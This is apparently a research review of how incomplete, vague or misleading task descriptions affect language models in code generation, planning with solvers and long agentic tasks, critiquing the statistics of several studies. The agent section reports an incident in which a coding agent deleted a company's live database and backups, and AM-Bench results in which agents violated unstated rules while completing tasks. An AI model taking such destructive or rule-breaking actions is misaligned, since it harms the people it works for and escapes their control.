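They examined 52 gains by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after words were made vaguer. They attribute 14 to new variable names and 14 to more general terms, such as "network" for "graph". In a similar example, each country's currency can be exchanged only for that of the next country, and the program must maximise the amount held in the last one. With the original wording, the model's program worked from the last country back to the first, so money from early exchanges never reached the end, and it returned 3 instead of 5. When "resources" replaced "currency", the program worked forwards and passed. Four other gains came from wording that turned out to be clearer than the original, so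 they were not the result of leaving something out.

In this account, a familiar word or limit leads the model to recall a known but unsuitable solution, and removing that word or limit makes the model work from the problem itself. But Akli and colleagues also describe LiveCodeBench as free of problems that the models saw in training. Both claims can be true only if the models are recalling solutions to similar problems.

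Models do sometimes fall back on a familiar solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, changed one element of the logic in each of 1,518 programming tasks and rewrote the descriptions to match. They multiplied the drop in success by the similarity between the new programs and the old solutions to get an index from 0 to 1. On the easier tasks, the index was 0.07 for the smallest general-purpose Qwen-2.5 model and zero for the largest, and changed constraints tended to give the highest values. On harder tasks, it remained substantial even for the largest model. But these models stuck to an old solution after the description had changed, whereas Akli and colleagues need evidence that a true statement in a description can trigger the wrong solution to that same problem.

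### Do several models improve on the same problems?

If a detail is misleading, several models should improve when it is removed. Akli and colleagues found 69 LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after the wording was made vaguer, and 27 that at least two solved only after a constraint was removed. No other model got worse on 33 problems in the first group and 14 in the second. Akli and colleagues present these 47 problems as consistent improvements, but some agreement between models would occur by chance.

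A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much. Suppose that every model's gains fall at random on the 1,055 problems, independently of the other models' gains. With vaguer words, a model gained 41.1 problems on average, so the probability p of a gain on any one problem is 41.1/1,055, or 3.9%. The expected number of problems with gains in at least two of ten models is

$$1055\left[1-(1-p)^{10}-10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}\right]$$

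This comes to about 58. For removed constraints, where p is 2.8%, it comes to about 32. The same assumptions, with losses also falling at random, give the other expected values:

| LiveCodeBench problems | Vaguer words: found | Vaguer words: chance | Constraint removed: found | Constraint removed: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in two or more models | 69 | 58 | 27 | 32 |
| Gains in three or more models | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
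| Gains in two or more models and no losses | 33 | 42 | 14 | 23 |

Random variation would typically change the counts in the first row by six or seven problems, so neither 69 nor 27 is unusual. The 47 problems without losses are fewer than the 65 that chance alone would produce.

The only figure well above chance is the 15 problems that three or more models gained with vaguer words. Misleading wording could explain some of them, but so could the calculation's false assumption that all problems are equally likely to switch. Some problems are so easy or so hard that no edit changes the result, while others are at the limit of what several models can do. Those borderline problems would produce more shared gains than the calculation predicts, and more losses too. Consistent with this, the 69 problems averaged 0.72 losses, compared with 0.41 for the average problem.

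Akli and colleagues checked whether weak tests explained the gains. The tests ran 91% of the lines in the newly successful programs, about the same share as in programs that passed before the edit and failed after it. This makes it less likely that the new programs were wrong, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote them.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to run each version many times and include harmless edits as a control. Akli and colleagues set the temperature to zero and expected identical output from identical text, but the typing errors show that a trivial edit can still change the result. Repeating only the original wouldn't measure that effect. If a constraint is misleading, a model should succeed more often without it than with several harmless rewordings that keep it. Success should fall again when researchers restore the constraint, and the same should happen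 in other models.

Repeated runs also make smaller effects detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that with one answer per HumanEval problem, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant, even when compared problem by problem. Averaging over many answers per problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

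### Details that do mislead

There is better evidence that false details cause failures. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the original tasks and added a confident but wrong suggestion, such as a mistaken guess about the cause of a bug. It tested five models on six benchmarks, and success rates fell in every case except Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro, which rose from 61.5% to 63.0%. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. GPT 5.5 fell from 76.5% to 58.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 67.9% to 61.7%.

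Wu and colleagues also ran a control that the deletion study lacks. They left the wrong suggestion in the text but identified it as a distraction in the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss on Terminal-Bench shrank from 46.7% to 3.3%, so the longer text was not the problem. A general warning about bad advice only reduced the loss to 18.3%.

Irrelevant details can also do harm, though the evidence is less consistent. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the more a distracting passage resembled the question, the longer models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer passages didn't make the models reason longer, which suggests that they mistook similar material for useful information. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested files that give coding agents background on a software project. The files increased the cost and the number of steps, but didn't significantly change how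 often the agents succeeded.

*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) added supposedly irrelevant constraints, such as "input is a palindrome", to 100 LiveCodeBench problems. One table shows Qwen2.5-Coder improving from 59% to 65% with the extra constraints, but the paper's scores for easy, medium and hard problems imply a fall to 43%. This contradiction makes the study doubtful support for the findings of Akli and colleagues, who cite its reported gains from retelling problems.

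Real task descriptions also contain false details. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that people who report bugs often add their own theory of the cause, and that agents frequently follow it when it is wrong. Deleting a wrong theory should help, but deleting a correct one may do harm, as removing suggested fixes did in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*. Someone who shortens a bug report therefore has to know whether the theory is right, but the agent is often being used to find that out.

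## Planning and optimisation problems with missing rules or objectives

A detail missing from a planning problem may be a rule about which actions are possible, a limit on the whole plan, or the quantity to minimise, whereas in a coding exercise a missing detail usually changes what a function should return. The harm depends partly on how much of the planning the language model does itself.

### Three ways to plan with a language model

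A model can write the plan directly, as the models in ConstraintBench did, or write a program that searches for one. It can also translate the description into a formal version (a precise list of rules and an objective) for a solver. A solver is a program that uses exact methods and, given enough time, can prove that no better answer exists.

Planners are programs that find sequences of actions, and most of them read PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL domain lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A separate problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

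Blocksworld, a standard test problem, has a robot arm that moves blocks one at a time. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have B on the table. The arm may lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the shortest plan has four steps: lift A, put it down, lift B, put it down. If the PDDL domain omits that precondition, a planner returns two steps, lifting B and putting it down. The planner can prove that no shorter plan exists under the rules it has, but the real arm can't carry out the plan because A is on top of B.

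A missing effect can instead rule out valid plans. Lifting A off B leaves nothing on top of B. If the domain omits that effect, B never becomes free to lift, and the planner reports that the problem has no solution.

The same gap has different consequences in the three approaches:

| Missing detail | Model writes the plan | Model writes a search program | Solver uses a formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
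| Precondition, such as "nothing on top of the block" | The plan may respect it anyway, since real blocks behave that way | Every plan may break it, unless the model adds the check to the code | The plan breaks it wherever that helps, unless the translation restores it |
| Constraint on the whole plan, such as a budget | The plan may stay within a sensible limit | The program ignores the limit, unless the model adds one | The plan exceeds the limit if that improves the objective |
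| Objective, such as "fewest steps" | The plan is often reasonable, but not reliably the best | The result depends on the search method | Any valid plan will do, unless the solver looks for the shortest by default |

A model that writes plans directly can apply common sense at any step, but with a solver, common sense can only be applied when translating the task into the solver's input or checking the result. The solver's search method also affects which plan it returns. For example, a breadth-first search tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on, so it finds the shortest plan even if nobody asked for the shortest one.

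### A proven optimum of the wrong problem

Let A and P again be the sets of acceptable and permitted results, and let f(y) be the cost of plan y. Because P contains A,

$$\min_{y\in P} f(y)\;\le\;\min_{y\in A} f(y)$$

Leaving out a rule can therefore lower the minimum objective value but never raise it. If the solver's answer obeys the missing rule, it is also the best answer to the full problem, since no plan in P is better. Otherwise the answer is invalid. If several plans tie for the minimum, whether the solver returns a valid one may depend on chance.

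The van that had to visit customer B first is a small example. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, provide a larger one. A company buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two roasteries and ships the coffee to three cafés as cheaply as possible. The following costs, which are not in the paper, follow from its prices and demands:

| Rule missing from the formal version | Lowest cost | Resulting plan |
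|---|---|---|
| None | 2,470 | Buys, roasts and ships 230 units |
| A roastery can't roast more beans than it receives | 1,780 | Buys no beans |
| A roastery can't ship more coffee than it roasts | 590 | Buys no beans and roasts nothing |
| Bean shipments can't be negative | No minimum | Ships ever larger negative amounts |

In the last case, the company can send N more units from supplier 3 to roastery 1 and N fewer to roastery 2, while supplier 1 sends N fewer to roastery 1 and N more to roastery 2. Every supplier and roastery still handles the same total, but the cost falls by 6N, and N has no upper limit.

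The task description doesn't state these rules, but a reader can infer the first two from its statements that one unit of beans makes one unit of coffee and that the roasteries start with no stock. When the language model missed one of those two, the solver's plan delivered coffee without buying beans or without roasting them, as the table shows.

Such plans are easy to recognise as absurd. Hao and colleagues' system, LLMFP, prompts the language model to check whether the result makes sense and lets it revise an earlier step. Without this check, the share of coffee problems that LLMFP solved optimally with GPT-4o fell from 64.7% to 55.3%, and the share on a staff-scheduling task fell from 92.2% to 27.3%. The check also catches ordinary mistakes, so these drops don't measure the effect of missing rules alone. It is less likely to catch a plausible plan that breaks a missing rule, such as a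 van route in the wrong order.

The missing detail can also be a fact about the starting state. Hao and colleagues tested LLMFP on 15 problems from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The descriptions listed which squares were next to each other. Some of the generated programs recorded those pairs but didn't rule out any others. The solver then treated distant squares as neighbours, because that made the solution shorter. PDDL avoids this problem by treating any fact missing from the starting state as false.

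### Restoring rules that nobody wrote down

In LLMFP, the language model first writes out the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints. It is prompted to look for unstated relations between each pair of decisions. Removing this step lowered GPT-4o's rate of optimal plans on the coffee problems from 64.7% to 8.6%.

This is good evidence that unstated rules matter in the coffee problem and that a model can often supply them. But the step also defines the goal and the decisions, so the loss may not come entirely from missing constraints. The effect on other tasks was smaller. The rate fell from 96% to 74% on dividing work among robots, but rose from 72% to 90% on choosing which warehouse stations a robot should visit. Across the five tasks, the average fell from 79.1% to 63.7%.

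Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, used a similar step for puzzles such as missionaries and cannibals, in which two groups must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. Before translating a puzzle into a formal version for a solver, a language model writes down rules that people take for granted, such as that crossing the river moves the boat. It then uses the solver's output to revise the formal version. Of 30 formal versions, 26 ran without syntax errors after revision, but only 15 gave the right answer.

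Sometimes the user's question doesn't say which change to test. In the coffee problems, one type of question asks why the company uses supplier 3 for roastery 1. The expected response is to solve the problem again without that supplier and compare the costs, but a model could also reasonably test the plan with the supplier. Hao and colleagues found that one worked example of each type of question improved results by an average of 24.2%, with the largest gain on this type. The example showed the model which change to test, which it couldn't reliably infer from the question.

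### When the objective is missing

In *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, Chen, Su and Cummings (2025) asked six models for a Python program to "plan a path" or "plan the shortest path" around obstacles on a grid. The two versions of the prompt were otherwise nearly identical and named the same algorithm.

One version of the prompt named Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. When this version left out the word "shortest", the programs from GPT-4o, Copilot and Grok 3 still found the shortest path. Mistral's and Gemini's programs prioritised speed, and DeepSeek's aimed for the shortest path but miscounted the length of diagonal moves. When the prompt included "shortest", every program except Gemini's found the shortest path on all three maps. Gemini's crashed on the hardest map.

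The improvement from three programs to five is weak evidence for the effect of the missing word. DeepSeek's first program already had the right objective, so its mistake was a bug. The researchers also analysed only one program per model and prompt, after allowing up to five attempts to get a usable one. But Mistral's and Gemini's choices show how defaults can differ. Both estimated the remaining distance by counting horizontal and vertical steps, which gives 2 for a diagonal move with a length of about 1.41. A search that uses estimates is guaranteed to find the shortest path if the estimates are never too high, but here they are too high for diagonal moves.

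Adding "shortest" also changed largely unrelated choices. When the prompt named an algorithm that explores the map at random and doesn't guarantee a shortest path, Copilot's program had a low limit on the number of attempts if the prompt asked for any path, but no limit if it asked for the shortest. The two programs would therefore differ in reliability and running time, neither of which the prompt mentioned. With so few programs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

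Hao and colleagues tested the same omission on plans that models wrote themselves. Their original prompts for four action-planning tasks didn't ask for the fewest steps, and they later added that instruction. With the instruction added, the share of optimal plans on 602 Blocksworld problems fell from 88.4% to 80.9% for OpenAI's o1-preview and from 41.5% to 35.2% for GPT-4o. On the same kind of problem with meaningless names, o1-preview's share rose from 31.9% to 39.0%.

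The instruction could do little to improve o1-preview's results on the ordinary Blocksworld problems. Without it, 90.9% of the model's plans were valid and 88.4% were optimal, so shortening every valid plan as far as possible would have raised the optimal share by only 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o had more to gain, with 56.1% valid plans, but did worse with the instruction. LLMFP didn't need the instruction because its designers had built the missing objective into the system, which looks for a plan of a given length and tries a longer one only after the solver has shown that none of that length exists.

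### Planning domains from incomplete descriptions

Direct evidence on missing planning rules is limited. In the closest experiments, the main ones of which date from 2024, models write PDDL from descriptions with different amounts of detail.

Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, asked seven models to write single actions from nine planning domains. They used three kinds of description. The shortest gives the action's name, the objects involved and one line on what it does, for example, that a hand unstacks block x from block y. The second adds the preconditions that the action makes false, here that x is clear, x is on y and the hand is empty. The third instead adds the same number of facts, chosen at random from the action's preconditions and effects.

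The random version is a useful control because it separates the value of particular rules from the value of having more text. But even the shortest description came with an explained list of every fact the domain can express. An entry such as "the hand is empty" is a strong hint about a missing precondition. Overall, Oswald and colleagues describe the larger models as moderately proficient at writing correct domains. They tested models from the LLaMA and StarCoder families, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

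They checked each action by putting it into the original domain and testing whether plans from each version worked in the other. This can show what kind of mistake the model made, which a single pass rate would not. In the Blocksworld example, a domain without the precondition produces a two-step plan that fails under the true rules, while the correct four-step plan still works in the faulty domain. An invented precondition can block correct plans but doesn't permit forbidden ones.

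*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two checks to planning domains for drones and also measures the share of problems for which a planner finds any plan. It defines an incomplete description as one that doesn't list every precondition and effect of an action, so almost any description in ordinary language is incomplete. The experiment compares ways of prompting a model, such as giving it a relevant example, but doesn't compare complete and incomplete descriptions of the same action.

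That strict definition is also why complete descriptions are unusual outside research. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) points out that users would already have to think in terms of PDDL to list every precondition and effect. It compares two templated styles, which spell out these conditions, with a natural style that gives only the general rules of the domain. The natural versions differ in both wording and detail, so a difference in scores could come from either. *NL2Plan* (2024) builds a complete PDDL domain and problem from a few sentences, using the language model to fill in the rest.

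A more direct test would be to delete one precondition at a time from a complete description, leave the rest unchanged and run the two checks. It would also need a paraphrase of the description as a control.

### Rewording, added constraints and shorter prompts

Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, used Sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems. They changed the story behind each problem while trying to keep its structure, and then added a misleading remark. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one formal version of every description. Of the 33 formal versions for each type of description, 30 represented the intended problem with the original text, 22 with the new story, and 10 with both the new story and the misleading remark.

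Pellegrino and Mauro meant to change the wording of problems without changing the requirements, but two of their problems come close to omitting details. In one, secret shoppers visit workers, and each worker must be visited by different shoppers. The new version turned the workers into law enforcement officers and removed some redundant numbers. All three models then left out the rule about different visitors, whereas only GPT-4 had done so with the original text. If the numbers were redundant, the new version still contained enough information to determine the right answer, and the models failed to use it. But the story changed at the same time, so the missing numbers may not have caused the errors.

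The other problem is to schedule the production of cars with different options. The new version is about knapsacks and never uses the word "schedule". No model produced a valid schedule from it. The models also treated the required number of each type of knapsack as a single total. The researchers read this as a sign that the models had memorised the original, but the new version also no longer stated clearly what to produce. These two problems account for five lost answers, compared with a net fall of eight, so missing information may explain part of the apparent effect of wording.

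The misleading remarks did more damage. Adding the word "maximise" to the Sudoku problem led all three models to write an optimisation problem, although the task was only to fill the grid correctly. Such remarks misled the models less when the description included an explicit formula.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested wording and constraints separately in *OPT-Engine*. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2, which either reasoned in text or wrote code for a solver. More complicated language hardly changed its accuracy when the mathematics stayed the same. Adding a constant to the objective, which doesn't change the best plan, also made little difference. But accuracy fell with both methods when the researchers added one or two simple constraints. In a knapsack problem, for example, the model had to choose exactly one of items 1 and 2, and choosing item 3 reduced the capacity by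 2 kg.

This experiment adds rules instead of removing them, but it is relevant to omission because the models sometimes left the new constraint out of their formal version. If a model already ignores a rule in some of its answers, deleting the rule from the description can't make those answers worse, so the loss measured in a deletion experiment will be smaller. Deleting an unusual constraint also turns the problem back into a textbook one, which models handle better. The formal version may then run without errors and produce a proven optimum that breaks the deleted rule.

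Their results also show which mistakes a solver can't prevent. On the hardest problems of finding a shortest tour through a set of cities, 88% of the answers were feasible when the model used a solver, but only 80% were optimal. For the 8% that were feasible but not optimal, the formal version must have had an extra rule or a wrong objective or number, or the program must have stopped before finding the optimum. Missing rules alone can't explain these answers, because the best answer to a problem with fewer rules is also the best answer to the true problem if it obeys all the true rules. When the model reasoned only in text, 64% of its answers were feasible and 2% were optimal.

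Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, compared concise and verbose prompts on 2,296 easy workflow problems, such as booking a business trip with several online services. With the verbose prompt, 77% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers were valid and 64% were optimal, compared with 60% and 46% with the concise prompt. But when Kang counted only problems that had a solution, Llama-3.1-405B with the concise prompt was among the strongest, with 85% valid and 69% optimal plans. The best prompt length therefore depends on the model. Kang generated both styles from the same specification, so the comparison tests how a problem is presented rather than the effect of deleting known requirements.

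Kang also had models translate the problems into a structured format for a planner, and counted the elements they missed or invented. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B included every required element and added nothing. DeepSeek-Coder-33B missed more than six elements per problem on average and invented more than six. Its output was in the correct format, but a planner given that output would often solve a different problem.

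Qian, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems*, changed only the order of the sentences in the problem descriptions. Shuffling them sometimes improved results on easy problems, though the results varied a lot. Deleting a sentence from the middle of a description also changes which sentences are next to each other, so small gains from deletion need the same caution here as in coding.

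### Removing the meaning of names

A reader can infer a good deal about an action from names such as "unstack" and "clear", even if its preconditions are missing. Researchers have tested how much models depend on such names by replacing them with meaningless ones and leaving every formal rule in place. The same plans remain valid, so any real drop in performance is due to the model.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in steps. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 with the normal names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. With names replaced, more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that weren't possible at that point, but it never refused to answer.

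Newer and stronger models lose less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems in PDDL from eight domains. The models had no tools and wrote the plans themselves:

| Model or planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
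| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

In four of the domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the original puzzle from its rules alone, which might have helped it recall a method. But its net loss was seven problems both in those domains and in the other four, so recognition doesn't explain why its losses were small.

Translating a task for a solver can also reduce a model's dependence on meaningful names. In Hao and colleagues' tests, o1-preview's rate of optimal Blocksworld plans fell from 88.4% to 31.9% when the names were meaningless. With LLMFP, the language model only had to copy the rules into a formal version, and the solver did the planning. Under the same change of names, GPT-4o's rate with LLMFP fell from 96.2% to 77.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 93.0% to 98.0%.

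This advantage depends on complete rules. If a description of "unstack" leaves out that the hand must be empty, a model can probably restore the condition from its knowledge of blocks and hands, but a meaningless action name would remove that clue. The studies of names keep all the preconditions, so they don't measure how much names make up for missing rules. To measure that, researchers would have to delete the same precondition from the versions with meaningful and meaningless names and compare how much performance drops.

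### Planning ability with complete rules

Corrêa and colleagues' results show that some language models can now plan, contrary to the older view. On a set of 360 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, which won a main track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 has 1,729. Debnath and colleagues reported lower scores in 2026, but they tested an older, weaker model, so their results don't contradict these.

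Any valid plan counted as a solution to the competition problems, however long it was. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Planners also need far less computing power. Each had one processor core and up to 30 minutes per problem, and often needed only seconds, while the language models required large clusters of specialised chips.

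The choice between a planner and a language model is less clear when the description is incomplete. A planner will find the best plan under the stated rules, even if that plan uses a shortcut that a missing rule would have forbidden. A language model may detect that the shortcut makes no sense, but these 360 problems had complete rules, so they didn't test this. A model that gets better at planning will also get better at finding such shortcuts, unless it fills in the missing rule first.

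## Agents that carry out long tasks from incomplete instructions

A missing detail can do more damage in an agent's long task than in a coding exercise. Someone can test a program written from an incomplete description and throw it away, but an agent's wrong assumption carries over into later steps, some of which can't be undone. A missing detail can also do less damage than in a coding exercise, because the agent may find it in a file, a database or an old message.

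### How an early assumption spreads

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to produce a quarterly report and spends 30 actions building a table for calendar quarters, when the user meant fiscal quarters. All the work is wasted, even though each action may be correct in itself.

To measure how quickly such an assumption takes hold, they gave agents 84 shortened task descriptions and supplied the missing detail partway through. They timed it as a share of the number of actions the agent needed with the full text. The agents couldn't ask for the detail. It simply arrived as a message from the user. On tool-use tasks, pass@3 was:

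| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (full text) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Supplying a missing goal after 10% of the actions recovered nearly all of the loss, but supplying it after 30% recovered only a quarter. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input is worth supplying until about halfway through the task. These figures hardly support that, since an input supplied after 30% of the actions recovered only 3 of the 24 points lost. Each group contains 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

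They explain the pattern with a bound on V(t), the value of learning the detail at time t:

$$V(t)\le V(0)\,\bigl(1-C(t)\bigr)$$

C(t) is the share of the work that already depends on the missing detail. It is defined as a share of the actions taken so far, but if the missing detail is the goal, every action depends on it. C(t) would then be 1 after the first step, and any later answer would be worthless. The bound makes sense only if C(t) is a share of the whole run.

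The bound also assumes that nobody can redo finished work. In code repair, however, an agent can edit its program again, and a constraint supplied after 90% of the actions still raised pass@3 from 0.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the full text. Part of this gain is artificial, because some of these tasks took only one action with the full text, so the constraint arrived at the first action however late it was scheduled.

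Some actions can't be repeated or reversed, so supplying a missing detail afterward doesn't help. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The instruction didn't restrict it to that copy, and it deleted the company's live database and its backups.

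### When the environment holds the answer

Agents can often look up what a description leaves out. In an example from *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, which the request doesn't mention. An agent that looks at the cart before ordering can notice these items and remove them.

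Agents often fail to look up information they need or to use information they already have. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In 11 runs, the agent never fetched the information it needed, and in 10, it had received the information but acted against it. A language model classified the failures, so these counts are approximate.

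They then added a second agent that searches for relevant facts before every action that changes something and can block the action. On the harder AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. Most of that gain came from instructions to explore first and to inspect contents instead of guessing, which alone raised the rate to 60.4%. On the easier tasks, the instructions raised it from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the second agent added another 6 points. The experiment didn't remove anything from the task descriptions, so it shows how well agents use their environment but not how much missing details lower the success rate.

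### Choosing which details to remove

Pu and colleagues, who work at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, built LHAW to measure that cost on long tasks. Gemini 3 Flash splits each task description into segments and labels each one as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or context. It then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is the harm done if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is the agent's chance of recovering the right one. The two scores determine which segments are most worth removing:

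$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

The exact name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't find the right one anywhere. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could look for it by listing the folder's contents. A detail with an obvious default scores 0.

Guessability is a model's rough estimate of the guessing ceiling, and it can miss cases where the remaining text implies the deleted detail. In one example, the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings was deleted. The calculation is still easy to infer because the shortened text names the attendance and salary files and asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings".

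Pu and colleagues therefore check each shortened description by having an agent attempt it several times. They compare the final states of the runs, meaning which of the benchmark's checkpoints each run passed:

| Class | What happens in the runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the final states differ |
| Benign | Every run succeeds |
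| New task | Every run fails in the same way, and a model acting as judge finds that all of them completed the task as now written |

After the new tasks were discarded, 146 of the shortened descriptions from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work at a simulated software firm, were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. Gemini 3 Flash's pass@3 was 19.2% when vague words replaced details and 29.6% when the same kinds of details were deleted.

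A few runs are not enough to classify a task reliably. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three runs in a row, which would make the task look outcome-critical. Agents rarely finish tasks in TheAgentCompany even with complete instructions, so Pu and colleagues had to choose 13 tasks by partial progress. In the outcome-critical group from this benchmark, the models solved 45% to 63% of tasks with the full text, so some failures in this group have nothing to do with the missing detail.

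### What LHAW found

The final collection has 285 shortened descriptions. Besides TheAgentCompany, they come from SWE-Bench Pro and from MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on using many different software tools. Average pass@3 was:

| Source of the tasks | Full text | Shortened | Shortened, and the agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
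| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% with the full task description to 60.5% with one segment removed and 38.7% with two removed. The other four models scored between 44.7% and 52.6% with one segment removed and between 35.5% and 43.5% with two. Each MCP-Atlas task appears only once in the collection, so the 38 descriptions missing one segment and the 62 missing two are for different tasks. The second missing segment may therefore not account for the whole difference in scores.

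Task selection also enlarges the drop on MCP-Atlas. Besides requiring success with the full text, Pu and colleagues filled half of the set with outcome-critical tasks, whose descriptions had led agents to fail every trial run. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of these tasks, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones. Its average was 47% with the chosen mix of 50, 30 and 20 tasks, but would be 61% with the mix used for SWE-Bench Pro (31, 34 and 35). On TheAgentCompany, selection by class made the drop smaller, because outcome-critical tasks were 68% of the usable candidates but only 47% of the final set. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks in each set.

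The results for different kinds of missing details are consistent with agents being able to look some of them up. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash solved 86.7% of tasks with the full text, 87.0% with an input missing, and 60.0% with the goal missing. An agent can search a code repository for the right file, but what the user wanted may not be written there. Missing inputs did far more harm on MCP-Atlas, where Opus 4.5 solved 40.8% of those tasks, about the same share as with a missing goal.

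In the runs with questions, the agent could use a tool to question a user played by GPT-4.1, which had the full task description. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 78% and GPT-5.2's from 42% to 74%. With questions allowed, Opus did better on tasks with two gaps (80.6%) than on those with one (73.7%). Missing information may be easier to notice when there is more of it, or the tasks with two gaps may be easier.

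The benefit on the other benchmarks varied:

- On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.
- On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained only 6.5 points.

The system prompt for these agents included a warning that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The gains therefore show how much asking questions can help when an agent already expects information to be missing.

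Pu and colleagues also varied what the agent was told about the user's time. In 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to answer and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its average checkpoint score rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so fewer than half as many questions produced roughly two-thirds of the gain.

### Finishing the task while breaking a rule

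AM-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, scores whether an agent reached the required result, as LHAW does, and also whether it broke a rule on the way. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as sorting email, merging data files and repairing a broken Python installation. Each task has a complete description and six weakened versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Unlike in LHAW, context includes the inputs, and a constraint is a limit on what the agent may open or do, not a threshold such as "the top five".

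Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) worked in each of four harnesses. With three runs per combination, this came to 20,160 runs, each with a limit of five minutes. Completion means producing the required result through the required steps, compliance means breaking none of the original rules, and success means both. The last column divides average tokens by the success rate, which gives an approximate cost per successful run:

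| Description | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 | 140,000 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 507,000 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 956,000 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 651,000 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 856,000 |
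| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 374,000 |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 | No successes |

When a constraint was missing rather than ambiguous, agents' completion rate was 5.2 points higher, but their compliance rate was 41.9 points lower. Agents without the constraint finished as many tasks as agents with the complete description but violated it in every run they finished, so measuring only completion would not have revealed the harm.

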